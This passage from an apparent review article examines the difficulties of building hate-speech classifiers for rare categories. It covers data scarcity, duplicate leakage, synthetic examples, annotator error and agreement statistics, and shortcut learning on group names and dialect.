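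Researchers still use the Jigsaw data. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports results on 1,500 comments drawn at random from the labelled ones. At the rate for the whole dataset, about four or five of them would be threats. Scarcity is a problem beyond Jigsaw too. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 English datasets suitable for distinguishing types of hate speech and names small, sparse and imbalanced data among the field's critical open issues.

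In a category this small, copies of one comment can make its phrasing look typical. If one vandal had pasted the same threat on thirty talk pages, those copies would make up 6 percent of all the threats. Copies can also raise a classifier's test score if some land in the training set and others in the test set, because the classifier may have memorized them. They are common enough on Twitter that Rahman and colleagues removed 8,000 duplicates from the 100,000 tweets in the Founta data. Near-duplicates, with a word or two changed, cause much the same problems and are harder to find.

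Arango and colleagues found that one team had accidentally put copies of the same hateful tweets in both its training and test sets. The team had tripled the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data, to make up for their rarity, before splitting the data. With 85 percent of tweets going to training, a hateful tweet in the test set has no copy in the training set only if both other copies also land in the test set. The chance of that is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2 percent, so the classifier had already trained on roughly 98 percent of the hateful test tweets. When Arango and colleagues split the data first and copied the tweets afterwards, the average F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6 percent.

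Generating new examples by machine seems better than copying old ones. In *A little goes a long way*, Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues (2020) kept 25 of the 478 threats. To make up for the rest, they briefly trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on those 25 and used it to generate 19 new comments for each. They automatically labeled every generated comment a "threat". They then trained BERT, a Google language model often used for classification, and tested it on the 211 real threats.

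| Threats in the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 real ones | 0% | 0% |
| 25 real ones, each repeated 20 times | 49% | 36% |
| 25 real ones and 475 written by GPT-2 | 15% | 62% |
| 478 real ones (with the full set of other comments) | 54% | 54% |

When trained on only 25 real threats, BERT flagged nothing. Adding examples generated by GPT-2 raised its recall above what it achieved with all 478 real threats, but most of the comments it flagged were not threats. Juuti and colleagues found that GPT-2 had more than tripled the number of words in the training set that appear on a list of offensive terms, and they warn that people might not consider all of its output toxic. If much of that output was swearing without a threat, BERT was learning to flag swearing as a threat. Simpler classifiers did better. With a mixture of generated and altered examples, three of them came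 close to the F1 they reached with all the real threats.

Today's models write far more convincing threats than GPT-2 did, which should reduce the number of wrong labels. But a classifier may still learn to tell machine-written positives from human-written negatives.

Builders can also pay people to write examples, sometimes ones meant to fool an existing classifier. This lets them request the kinds of comments they are missing, such as polite attacks on a small religious group, and get equal numbers of hateful and harmless comments. However, the comments reflect the stereotypes the writers know. Someone who writes fifty insults in an afternoon is also likely to fall into a pattern, and to leave out the in-jokes and references to earlier remarks that are common in real threads.

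### Letting older classifiers choose

People who build search engines have long had a similar problem. To test an engine, they need to know which of millions of documents are relevant to a query, but they can't read them all. They usually use pooling, in which several different systems rank the documents and people judge only those that at least one system ranks highly.

Rahman and colleagues used pooling to collect examples of hate speech. They began with a large random sample of tweets, chosen without keywords. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five existing datasets and scored the whole sample with all 25 resulting models. Any tweet that at least one model scored above a set threshold went into the pool, and people labelled a random selection from it. Rahman and colleagues found that taking only the top-scoring tweets gave a narrower range of hate speech, although it would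 have been more efficient.

In the final dataset, 14 percent of tweets were hateful, so finding 100 hateful tweets took about 700 labels. The 9,667 tweets labelled over the whole project came from 9,534 accounts, none of which wrote more than 15 of them.

To test whether pooling finds hate that keyword search would miss, Rahman and colleagues measured what they call relative coverage, the number of hateful tweets without any word from a list of hate terms divided by the number with one. Their dataset scored 14.6 percent and the Founta data 10.4 percent. They assigned zero to four keyword-based datasets, reasoning that a dataset restricted to tweets with listed words can't contain hate without them. The zero is doubtful for Waseem and Hovy's data, since they searched for topics as well as slurs. Wiegand and colleagues, using a different word list, found no abusive word in 56 percent of that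 dataset's abusive tweets.

The gain over the Founta data is also small in absolute terms, because the 14.6 percent is fewer than a hundred tweets. Although Rahman and colleagues searched without keywords, two thirds of the tweets in their test set contained a listed hate term. The models had probably learned from the older datasets to give such words high scores, and annotators never saw hate that all 25 models scored low.

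To depend less on old datasets, Rahman and colleagues also tried active learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled tweets, selects the next one for a person to label, and retrains with that label included. They started with five hateful and five harmless tweets and had the model always select the tweet it rated most likely to be hateful. After labelling half the tweets, people had found about 80 percent of the hateful ones, while random selection would have found about 50 percent.

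However, the model could select only from tweets already in the pool. Rahman and colleagues think this made active learning look worse than it is, since the full sample would have offered more to choose from. But the restriction may just as well have made active learning look better, because one tweet in seven in the pool was hateful, compared with about one in 340 in a raw stream. In a raw stream, a model with five examples of hate could easily select harmless tweets for labeling or keep finding the same kind of hate.

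### Hate without hateful words

Implicit hate is hate expressed through stereotypes, sarcasm or metaphor instead of slurs and insults. Searching for slurs misses most of it, and searching by topic finds more, but mainly about the chosen topics. The datasets in which Wiegand and colleagues found the most implicit abuse also had the strongest topic artefacts, so a classifier trained on them may label a subtle sexist remark correctly only because it contains the word "football".

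Wiegand (2021) argues in *Implicitly abusive language* that existing datasets make implicit abuse hard to learn, and proposes studying its subtypes separately. One dataset that follows this approach contains tweets in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women are the subject of a verb with a negative sense, as in "ALL women blab on social media." Searching for this sentence pattern is an effective way to find hateful tweets, since annotators judged 57 percent of the tweets to be hateful.

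In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers trained on those tweets could recognise implicit hate in other kinds of sentence. Their three simple classifiers reached F1 scores of 71 to 74 percent on tweets from the same dataset, but only 51 to 59 percent on more varied tweets that other researchers had gathered without the pattern. The varied tweets also attacked other groups, but this explains only part of the drop, because the classifiers still scored only 52 to 65 percent on attacks against the original four groups.

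When Parent and colleagues moved a fifth of the varied tweets into the training data, scores on the rest rose to between 65 and 71 percent. They conclude that the single sentence pattern had limited what the classifiers learned. That is plausible, but the two datasets also had different annotators and guidelines, so the classifiers would have learned the new annotators' labeling habits from the added tweets along with the new kinds of sentence.

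## How reliable are human labels for rare categories?

Base rates, training sets and test scores all depend on human labels, which are sometimes wrong. For a rare category, most of the positive labels from even a careful annotator can be wrong, just as most of a classifier's flags can.

Suppose an annotator reads a million random comments, of which 2,900 are hateful, the average rate in the Twitter audit. If the annotator catches 80 percent of the hateful comments and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, the result is 2,320 correct flags and 9,971 wrong ones, so 81 percent of the comments labelled hateful are harmless. For violent hate speech, with 250 cases in a million, the same error rates would make 98 percent of the positive labels wrong. The negative labels would still be almost all correct, because only 580 of the nearly 988,000 comments labelled harmless would be hateful.

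Such errors also distort the base rate itself. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Pinterest's labels come from a language model, but the formula applies equally to people. If b is the true base rate, r the annotator's recall and f the false positive rate, then

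measured rate = rb + f(1 − b)

For the annotator above, the measured rate is 1.23 percent, more than four times the true 0.29 percent. If r and f are known, a standard correction, (measured rate − f) / (r − f), recovers the true rate. But the correction needs a very exact value of f. If researchers thought the annotator wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of harmless comments instead of 1 percent, they would calculate a base rate of 0.04 percent. Dobi and colleagues therefore watch the false positive rate at least as closely as recall, and apply the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

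Searching for likely violations before labelling reduces the problem. If 3 percent of the comments an annotator reads are hateful, the same error rates make only 29 percent of the positive labels wrong. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, a paper from Meta, describes a similar approach. Violations are often below 0.1 percent of content, so Meta uses a classifier to pick out likely ones for labellers. The gain is probably smaller than the 29 percent figure implies, because the harmless comments that a search turns up tend to resemble hate speech, so annotators will mistake more of them for it.

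### What a majority vote can fix

The usual safeguard is to have three people label each comment and use the majority's answer. This works very well if their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that at least two of the three wrongly flag a harmless comment is then 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. The majority also catches 89.6 percent of hateful comments, compared with 80 percent for a single annotator.

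| In a million comments, 2,900 of them hateful | Correct positive labels | Wrong positive labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 2,320 | 9,971 | 81% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 2,598 | 297 | 10% |
| Majority of three, errors on the same confusing comments | 2,598 | 9,971 | 79% |

The last row shows what happens when some harmless comments are much more confusing than others. Suppose 2 percent of harmless comments are confusing, such as crude insults or quotations of slurs, and each annotator flags half of these but no other harmless comments. Each annotator still has a false positive rate of 1 percent. But a majority vote of three annotators also flags half of the confusing comments, and so would a majority vote of thirty-one. Voting reduces errors caused by lapses of attention, because different annotators make them on different comments, but it doesn't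 correct errors on comments that half of readers find hateful.

Real errors seem to be closer to the last row than to the second. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts at Pinterest check false positives, they rarely find plainly harmless content and typically find borderline material close to what the policy forbids. Annotators also share instructions, so they share any misunderstanding those instructions cause. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) warns that annotators who agree closely but are often wrong are all making the same mistake, perhaps because they misread the policy in the same way.

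### People miss what they rarely see

Rarity itself can also lead annotators to make the same errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, cite evidence of it among radiologists looking for cancer, airport staff checking luggage and people matching fingerprints. The effect seems to occur even when the target is serious. In the experiments reported in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, people missed rare targets more often whether or not the targets were threatening.

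Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects labels for training AI in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They first reanalysed an experiment in which university students sorted pictures of white blood cells into normal cells and blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of blood cancer. Three specialists had established the right answers. Before each block, the students were told what share of the pictures showed blasts, but they got no feedback after the practice rounds. One group of 39 students saw blocks with 25, 50 and 75 percent blasts. Another 57 started at 50 percent and then worked through twelve blocks at either 10 or 90 percent.

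As blasts became rarer, the students missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10 percent of the pictures showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1 percent of them. Epping and colleagues then simulated majority votes by sampling answers from up to seven students for each picture. In most conditions, larger crowds made fewer errors of both kinds, but at 10 percent blasts, they missed more blasts than smaller crowds.

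A majority vote makes the typical student's answer more likely to win, and here the typical student was slightly more likely to miss a blast than to spot it. If every blast were equally hard to spot and each student missed it 51.1 percent of the time, a majority of three would miss it 51.6 percent of the time.

The second study was a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged the same kind of cell pictures. A third of the pictures had known answers, which the app revealed after each judgement and used to rank the players. Epping and colleagues wanted labels for the rest, 20 percent of which showed blasts. They randomly divided the app's users into four groups. For two groups, 20 percent of the known-answer pictures were blasts, the same share as in the unlabelled pictures, and for the other two groups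 half were. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no while the other used a slider to give the probability of a blast.

When blasts made up 20 percent of the feedback, individuals missed about 35 to 40 percent of blasts and wrongly flagged about 10 to 15 percent of normal cells. Raising the share to half made people miss fewer blasts and wrongly flag more normal cells, although the pictures they labelled were the same. In the groups with 20 percent blasts in the feedback, combining nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28 percent of blasts, while averaging nine people's probability estimates missed far fewer.

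The best results came from correcting the probabilities afterwards. Epping and colleagues used the known-answer pictures to fit a curve that turns a stated probability p into a more accurate one, q:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Fitting the curve to each person separately made results worse in the group with 20 percent feedback, where individuals missed nearly 60 percent of blasts. The averages of nine corrected answers were still much too low. Roughly three quarters of the pictures with an average between about 29 and 43 percent were blasts, but they would be labeled as normal cells. When the researchers fitted the curve a second time, to the averages, the miss rate fell to about 9 percent, with a false alarm rate of about 3 percent. Image classifiers trained on the various sets of labels mostly reproduced these differences.

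A news site could copy this recalibration method, but could not apply it directly to random comments. If labelers miss 9 percent of harmful comments and wrongly flag 3 percent of harmless ones, about one in eight positive labels would be wrong at 20 percent prevalence. At 0.29 percent prevalence, 92 percent would be wrong. The method makes more sense for a pool that a search has already enriched with harmful comments.

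The students' and players' labels for cells could be checked against specialists' answers, but hate speech often has no such outside check. Epping and colleagues note that the effect may differ in strength and form in content moderation. According to Lyu and colleagues, it can even reverse when people get no feedback, don't know the base rate and are applying a vague standard. People may then widen the category as examples become rare. In one experiment that Lyu and colleagues cite, people who saw fewer unethical research proposals began to judge more of the ambiguous ones unethical. Deciding whether a comment is hateful is arguably more like judging those proposals than like looking for a gun in a suitcase.

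Annotators who know that hate is rare, or who get regular feedback, may miss more of it, while those working alone from a loose definition may call more offensive comments hateful. Lyu and colleagues consider the evidence that people miss rare targets much more consistent than the evidence that they widen their definitions. Either effect could lead an annotator to apply a different standard to a random sample than to comments collected by keyword, a third of which are hateful, even with identical instructions.

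### Why 99 percent agreement can mean very little

Dataset builders usually check their labels by measuring how often annotators agree. For a rare category, the plain percentage is almost useless, because two people who flag hardly anything will agree on nearly every comment. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

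Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 1,000 comments, with 5 in common. They agree on these 5 and on the 985 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 99 percent. If each had flagged 1 percent at random, they would have agreed 0.01² + 0.99² of the time, or 98.02 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. If they share only 1 flag, raw agreement falls only to 98.2 percent, but kappa drops to 0.09.

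For a rare category, kappa is close to the chance that a second annotator will confirm a first annotator's flag, which in the two examples is 5 in 10 and 1 in 10. In a balanced set, the same kappa corresponds to a much higher chance. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) had students label a collection in which about 48 percent of the texts were toxic. The students' agreement was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure closely related to kappa. With that agreement and that share of toxic texts, a second student would confirm a toxic label about three times in four.

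In the Twitter audit, Tonneau and colleagues had three annotators label each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. These figures may not reflect how well annotators agreed on hate speech in particular, because offensive tweets are far more common than hateful ones and disagreements about what counts as offensive can dominate the result.

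Annotators labelled scams separately in part of the sample. Their raw agreement on scams exceeded 97 percent, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across the eight languages, which means that when one annotator called a tweet a scam, another would have agreed only about a quarter of the time. Kappa for adult content was much higher, at 0.71, so rarity alone doesn't explain the low figure for scams. Tonneau and colleagues say that scams are both rare and harder to label consistently.

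When a category has almost no examples, kappa becomes too unstable to interpret. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had four native speakers label 158 half-minute segments of Punjabi songs. Kappa was 0.65 for toxicity and 0.84 for profanity, but −0.0016 for casteism (derogatory or discriminatory references to caste groups). The casteism value, which would normally indicate no agreement beyond chance, is exactly what results if one annotator flags one segment and nobody flags anything else. If a second annotator had flagged the same segment, kappa would have been 0.33. Kappa could not be calculated for harmful religious content because all the ratings were the same.

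A kappa near zero for a rare category may reflect a bad definition or too few cases. Kaur and colleagues suspect both, since annotators often need context to tell an insult from a mention of caste identity. Most of the dataset's other segments (2,238 of 2,396) had only one annotator each. The shared sample was meant to show whether those single judgements could be trusted, but it can't show this for casteism.

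### How the Twitter audit checked its labels

The Twitter audit is a good test of what careful labelling can achieve, because its base rates depend on a few hundred positive labels. Tonneau and colleagues recruited 36 annotators, three for each language or country, and screened them for fluency, experience and local knowledge. The annotators worked from a codebook, and when all three gave a tweet different labels, they discussed it until they agreed on one.

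As the first of two further safeguards, the researchers hid four positive examples in each batch of 2,500 tweets: two hateful tweets from earlier datasets and two generated examples of scams or adult content. Annotators who missed any of these had to relabel the whole batch until they caught all four.

Planting tweets already known to be hateful is a good way to detect an annotator who clicks "neutral" without reading, but it is a weak test of recall. An annotator who catches only half of all hateful tweets still has a one in four chance of catching both planted ones on the first attempt, and can try again after failing. The planted tweets may also be easier to recognize than the other hateful tweets, since older datasets contain many slurs and other obvious wording. Because every planted tweet was hateful, the tests could not detect an annotator who flagged too much.

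As a second safeguard, the first author checked every tweet that anyone had marked as hateful. This review can remove most of the false positives, which would otherwise outnumber the true positives in a rare category, and it can recover a hateful tweet that two of three annotators missed. It also takes little time, because so few tweets need a second look. But one person's reading of the policy then affects every positive label in the dataset.

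Neither safeguard could recover a hateful tweet that all three annotators missed. If each annotator independently misses 20 percent of hateful tweets, all three will miss fewer than 1 percent. But if a fifth of hateful tweets are so indirect that each annotator catches only one in ten of them, all three will miss 73 percent of that group, or about 15 percent of all hateful tweets. Even if the annotators caught everything else, the true base rate would then be about 0.34 percent instead of 0.29. The annotators saw only each tweet's text, so all three could easily miss coded language or a reply that is hateful only because of the tweet it answers.

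Reviewing a random sample of the tweets that nobody flagged would reveal such misses, but the sample would have to be very large, because only about one unflagged tweet in 2,000 would be hateful in this example.

### When annotators disagree for good reasons

Two attentive people can understand a comment in the same way and still disagree about whether it is hateful. So far we have treated disagreement as a sign of error, but whether it is a problem depends on what the classifier's builder asked the labelers to do.

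Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply a written rule even if they disagree with it, from descriptive labelling, in which they give their own opinions. In prescriptive labelling, disagreement between annotators means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and the builder should fix the problem. In descriptive labelling, disagreement may be what the builder wants to learn about, although careless answers get mixed in with real opinions.

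To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave 200 tweets to 60 annotators, randomly divided into groups of 20.

| What the group received | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

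The short definition made no useful difference. Annotators who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those giving their own opinions, which suggests that they also relied on opinion. Many datasets define hate speech in a sentence or two and then treat the majority's answer as the truth. On this evidence, their labels reflect the opinions of a few annotators more than a shared rule. Detailed guidelines did produce agreement, but only about what the guidelines meant, and annotators would agree just as well if the guidelines defined hate speech badly.

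Trained staff disagree even when they have written rules. The Twitter audit's annotators had a detailed codebook, but their agreement was only 0.50 on a random stream, where clear cases of hate are scarce. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of experienced moderators on a popular Reddit forum whose kappa was 0.46.

Gordon and colleagues studied how disagreement among labelers affects classifier scores. If six of ten people consider a comment toxic, a classifier that agrees with them counts as right in a standard test, even though the other four would say it was wrong. Some of those four labels may be slips rather than settled opinions, so the researchers first estimated how often a label differs from the one that person would usually give. They used repeated answers where a dataset asked the same person the same question twice, and patterns in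 the labels where it didn't. They then compared the classifier's decision with each person's usual label instead of the majority label.

For Jigsaw's toxicity data, where classifiers had reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, a hypothetical classifier that predicted every majority label perfectly scored only 0.73 on this measure. A better classifier could not close the gap, because any decision about a contested comment will contradict somebody. This matters more for a site that wants its readers to accept its decisions than for a newspaper with a clear written policy, whose moderators need to apply the policy correctly even when many readers would have decided differently.

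Annotators can resolve some disagreements by reviewing their answers. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators per language read Reddit comments in their threads and described what each toxic comment implied, including whom it targeted and what it said about them. For 47 English comments that all three considered toxic, the annotators reviewed their differing answers and sorted them by cause. Some were mistakes. In other cases, both answers were right, as when a comment about an earthquake in Turkey implied one thing about Turkish Muslims and another about the country's president.

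The annotators originally gave identical answers for between 34 and 82 percent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72 percent for every question. Most of the remaining differences came from readings that each annotator recognized as reasonable. Schouten and colleagues take this as evidence of good data, but the annotators were judging their own disagreements, and only on comments they already agreed were toxic. Across the six languages, kappa for whether a comment was toxic averaged only 0.42.

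Disagreement is also partly predictable. *Venire* (2024), which describes a system for sending contested comments to a panel of moderators, reports that a model predicted whether people would disagree about a comment's toxicity with 70 percent accuracy, or 73 percent when its input also included who the raters were. Some annotators disagree with the majority much more often than others. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared individual annotators with the majority vote in several datasets. In a dataset of emotion labels, almost a third of the annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority on disgust. In another, which labelled texts as positive or negative, Black annotators agreed with the majority slightly less than white annotators did, at 0.37 against 0.42. The researchers did not test for such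 group differences in hate speech labels.

The choice of labellers can change which comments a classifier removes. *Jury Learning* (2022), a follow-up to work by Gordon and colleagues, presents a method that lets developers specify the mix of people whose judgement the classifier imitates. When practitioners chose their own mixes, 14 percent of the classifier's decisions changed.

For rare categories, the rule for combining annotators' votes can matter even more. In a set of 24,000 tweets that Gordon and colleagues discuss, a majority of annotators labelled 5 percent as hate speech, but all annotators agreed on that label for only 1.3 percent. Requiring a unanimous vote would cut the number of positive examples by about three quarters and leave mostly the hate that is easiest to recognise. Many datasets include only the combined label, so their users can't tell a unanimous case from one that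 passed by a single vote. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's labels as well, so that later users can choose a different rule.

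## What do classifiers learn in place of the intended category?

A classifier can fail to learn the intended category even when every label is correct. Training reduces the difference between the classifier's scores and the labels, and any feature that separates comments with different labels helps do this, even if it is unrelated to the policy. When a classifier relies on an unrelated feature, researchers call that feature a shortcut.

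### How a word takes the place of a meaning

Suppose a training set has 10,000 comments, 100 of them hateful. The name of a religious group appears in 60 of the hateful comments and 20 of the harmless ones. During training, each hateful comment with the name raises the weight the classifier gives the name, and each harmless one lowers it. The weight rises until a comment with the name scores about 0.75, because 60 of the 80 comments with the name are hateful. A program that flags only the comments with the name makes 60 mistakes (40 missed comments and 20 wrong flags), compared with 100 for a program that flags nothing.

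To do better on comments with the name, the classifier would have to learn what distinguishes the 20 harmless ones from the 60 hateful ones. Twenty examples are very few to learn from, and getting all of them right would raise accuracy only from 99.4 to 99.6 percent.

A test on held-out comments from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because about three in four flags will look correct there too. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, point out that such a test assumes new comments will resemble the collected ones. They consider this unlikely for hate speech, because definitions vary, dataset builders collect comments from places where hate is unusually common, and online language changes quickly.

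Models often use shortcuts even when better features are available. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), this tends to happen when the shortcut is easier to learn than the relevant feature, or less noisy. A word is an extreme case of both, because it is either in the comment or not, while contempt for a group can be worded in any number of ways.

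### Why rare categories suffer more

With very few positives, a feature can match the labels by pure coincidence. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, imagine a yes-or-no feature that half of all examples have, regardless of their category. The first positive either has the feature or lacks it, and each further positive has a one in two chance of being the same. The chance that all n positives are the same is therefore

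2^(1 − n)

With five positives, this probability is 1 in 16, so about 625 out of 10,000 irrelevant features would match all five. With ten positives about 20 would match, and with twenty almost certainly none. Chance matches with every positive therefore stop mattering long before a category has as many examples as the 478 threats in Jigsaw's Wikipedia data. But an artefact of how someone searched for examples is just as strong with 5,000 positives as with 50.

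Harmless examples can correct both kinds of mistake, but only if they contain the misleading feature. Half of the harmless examples have Hackstein and Bender's imaginary feature, so the classifier quickly learns that it is useless. A group's name is much rarer, and 1,000 random harmless comments might include only about ten that use it innocently. Adding too many harmless examples can also hurt performance. In an experiment with medical images, Hackstein and Bender gave a classifier 100 positives, most of them from one hospital, and varied the number of negatives. Adding negatives at first made it rely less on the hospital's typical colours, but at 30 negatives per positive its performance dropped again.

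A large model can also memorise the exceptions to a shortcut instead of learning a general rule. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in simulations and on two image datasets that making models larger could improve their average results while worsening results for small groups of examples that contradict the shortcut. They attribute this to training favouring solutions that require memorising few examples. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions, which in the example above would be the 20 harmless comments with the name and the 40 hateful ones without it.

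A model can still learn the real rule when a strong shortcut is available. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small models to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut was right for half of the training examples, no better than guessing, none of 30 two-layer models learned the real rule. When it was right for 90 percent, 23 of 30 did. Chou and Hoang think that once a model has learned the shortcut, the examples it fits no longer produce errors, so the model then learns mostly from the exceptions. Simpler, one-layer models got stuck on the shortcut.

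This experiment doesn't justify expecting the same from a comment classifier. It had about 1,600 exceptions, all of which followed an exact rule of arithmetic. A developer with 20 harmless comments that mention a religious group has far fewer exceptions, and no exact rule connects them. The experiment also varied the strength of the shortcut, not the rarity of a category.

### Names of groups

Jigsaw found the best-known shortcut in comment moderation in its early toxicity models, which gave very high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) counted how often 51 words for groups appeared in toxic comments and in all comments in the training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The last column shows the figures their counts imply if the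 whole collection had the same share of toxic comments as their test set, about 9.6 percent.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with it | Share of all comments with it | Toxic share of comments with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | about 11% |

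Comments with "black" were hardly more toxic than average, perhaps because the word has many other uses. Most comments with "gay" were toxic, so a classifier that labelled them all toxic based on that word alone would usually have been right. The collection had only about 270 harmless comments with "gay".

Dixon and colleagues addressed this by adding harmless examples of the most affected words. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, assuming that encyclopedia text is not toxic. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5 percent were harmless. Because toxic comments tend to be short, they also balanced the additions by length. Otherwise, the classifier could have learned that a group's name is harmless only in long texts. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages to check that any improvement didn't come simply from having more data.

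They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences made by inserting different group names into the same harmless and toxic phrases. For each name, they measured how far the false positive rate differed from the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total was 74.1 for the original model, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the repaired model, about 29 percent lower than the original. Much of the remaining difference may have persisted because people in a discussion write about themselves and each other, while encyclopedia articles don't.

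The area under the ROC curve on ordinary held-out comments was 0.960 for the original model and 0.959 for the repaired one, so a developer who looked only at this figure would have had no reason to prefer the repaired model.

These were small neural networks by today's standards, but later research has found the same pattern in newer models and other datasets. *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective* (Zhang, Chen and Yang, 2023) found more than 80 neutral words for groups among the words closely associated with the hateful label in nine hate speech datasets. Many of these words were common to several datasets. The paper also found neutral sentence patterns that were specific to one dataset. In one dataset, so many hateful comments contained "Trump is" that a classifier flagged a comment saying "Trump is wrong" about America never having been great. Jin, Wanner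 and Koya (2025), cited by Parent and colleagues, found that hate speech models still gave texts higher scores for mentioning particular groups.

Classifiers treat group names differently, in ways that partly follow social stereotypes. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 100 times on different parts of a collection of posts from Gab. They estimated each group's stereotype from how close its name was to words for warmth and competence in a standard set of word vectors. BERT was more likely to label harmless posts hateful when they mentioned groups whose names were further from both kinds of words. It wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexual people, but only 3 percent of those that mentioned Buddhists.

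To see whether stereotypes also affect annotators, the researchers had 857 American adults rate eight groups and then label 56 disputed Gab posts about them. For each extra point of competence on an eight-point scale, people gave posts about a group 3 percent more hate labels. This small effect runs opposite to the pattern among the Gab collection's trained annotators, who applied hate labels less often for groups stereotyped as more competent. So the classifiers can't simply have copied the bias of these 857 people. A simpler explanation is that Gab users more often attack certain groups, which are often those with the worst stereotypes. The study shows that errors and stereotypes go together, but it can't separate the effect of annotators' bias from that of uneven attacks.

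### Dialect and swearing

A classifier can penalise people for how they write even if they never mention a group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and trained classifiers on the Davidson and Founta data.

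The classifier trained on the Davidson data labeled 46.3 percent of harmless tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of harmless tweets in English typical of white users. For the classifier trained on the Founta data, the corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0 and 4.5 percent. The researchers then ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. Tweets by Black authors were about 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive.

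Much of this seems to come from words that are rude in one dialect and ordinary in another. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent, although speakers of the dialect consider both sentences harmless. The bias affected hate speech labels much less. The Davidson classifier wrongly labeled 0.8 percent of tweets in African American English as hate speech, compared with 3.8 percent of white-aligned tweets.

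Part of the problem comes from the annotators. Sap and colleagues paid online workers to judge 1,351 tweets. When workers saw only the text, they said a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5 percent of their answers. This fell to 33.1 percent for workers told the likely dialect, and to 30.1 percent for those asked to consider the author's likely race. Some of the drop may come from workers not wanting to seem prejudiced. Even so, people labeled the same tweet differently depending on what they believed about its author, and a classifier that sees only the text doesn't have that information.

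Classifiers also often learn to detect swearing instead of hatred. Fortuna and colleagues argue that datasets often place hate speech under a wider heading such as "toxic" or "abusive", and that models then learn the more frequent kinds of comment, such as insults, and do worse on hate speech. The Davidson data, for example, contain about 13 offensive tweets for each hateful one. If a developer merged the two into one category, a classifier that recognised every offensive tweet and missed every hateful one would still have a recall of 93 percent.

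### Quoting hate to oppose it

Someone who writes "It's a lie that this religion breeds criminals" repeats most of a hateful sentence to reject it. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, but a classifier that has learned only which phrases go with hate will treat both the same way. The usual training data do little to correct this, because searching for hateful phrases finds few such comments and annotators may disagree about how to label them.

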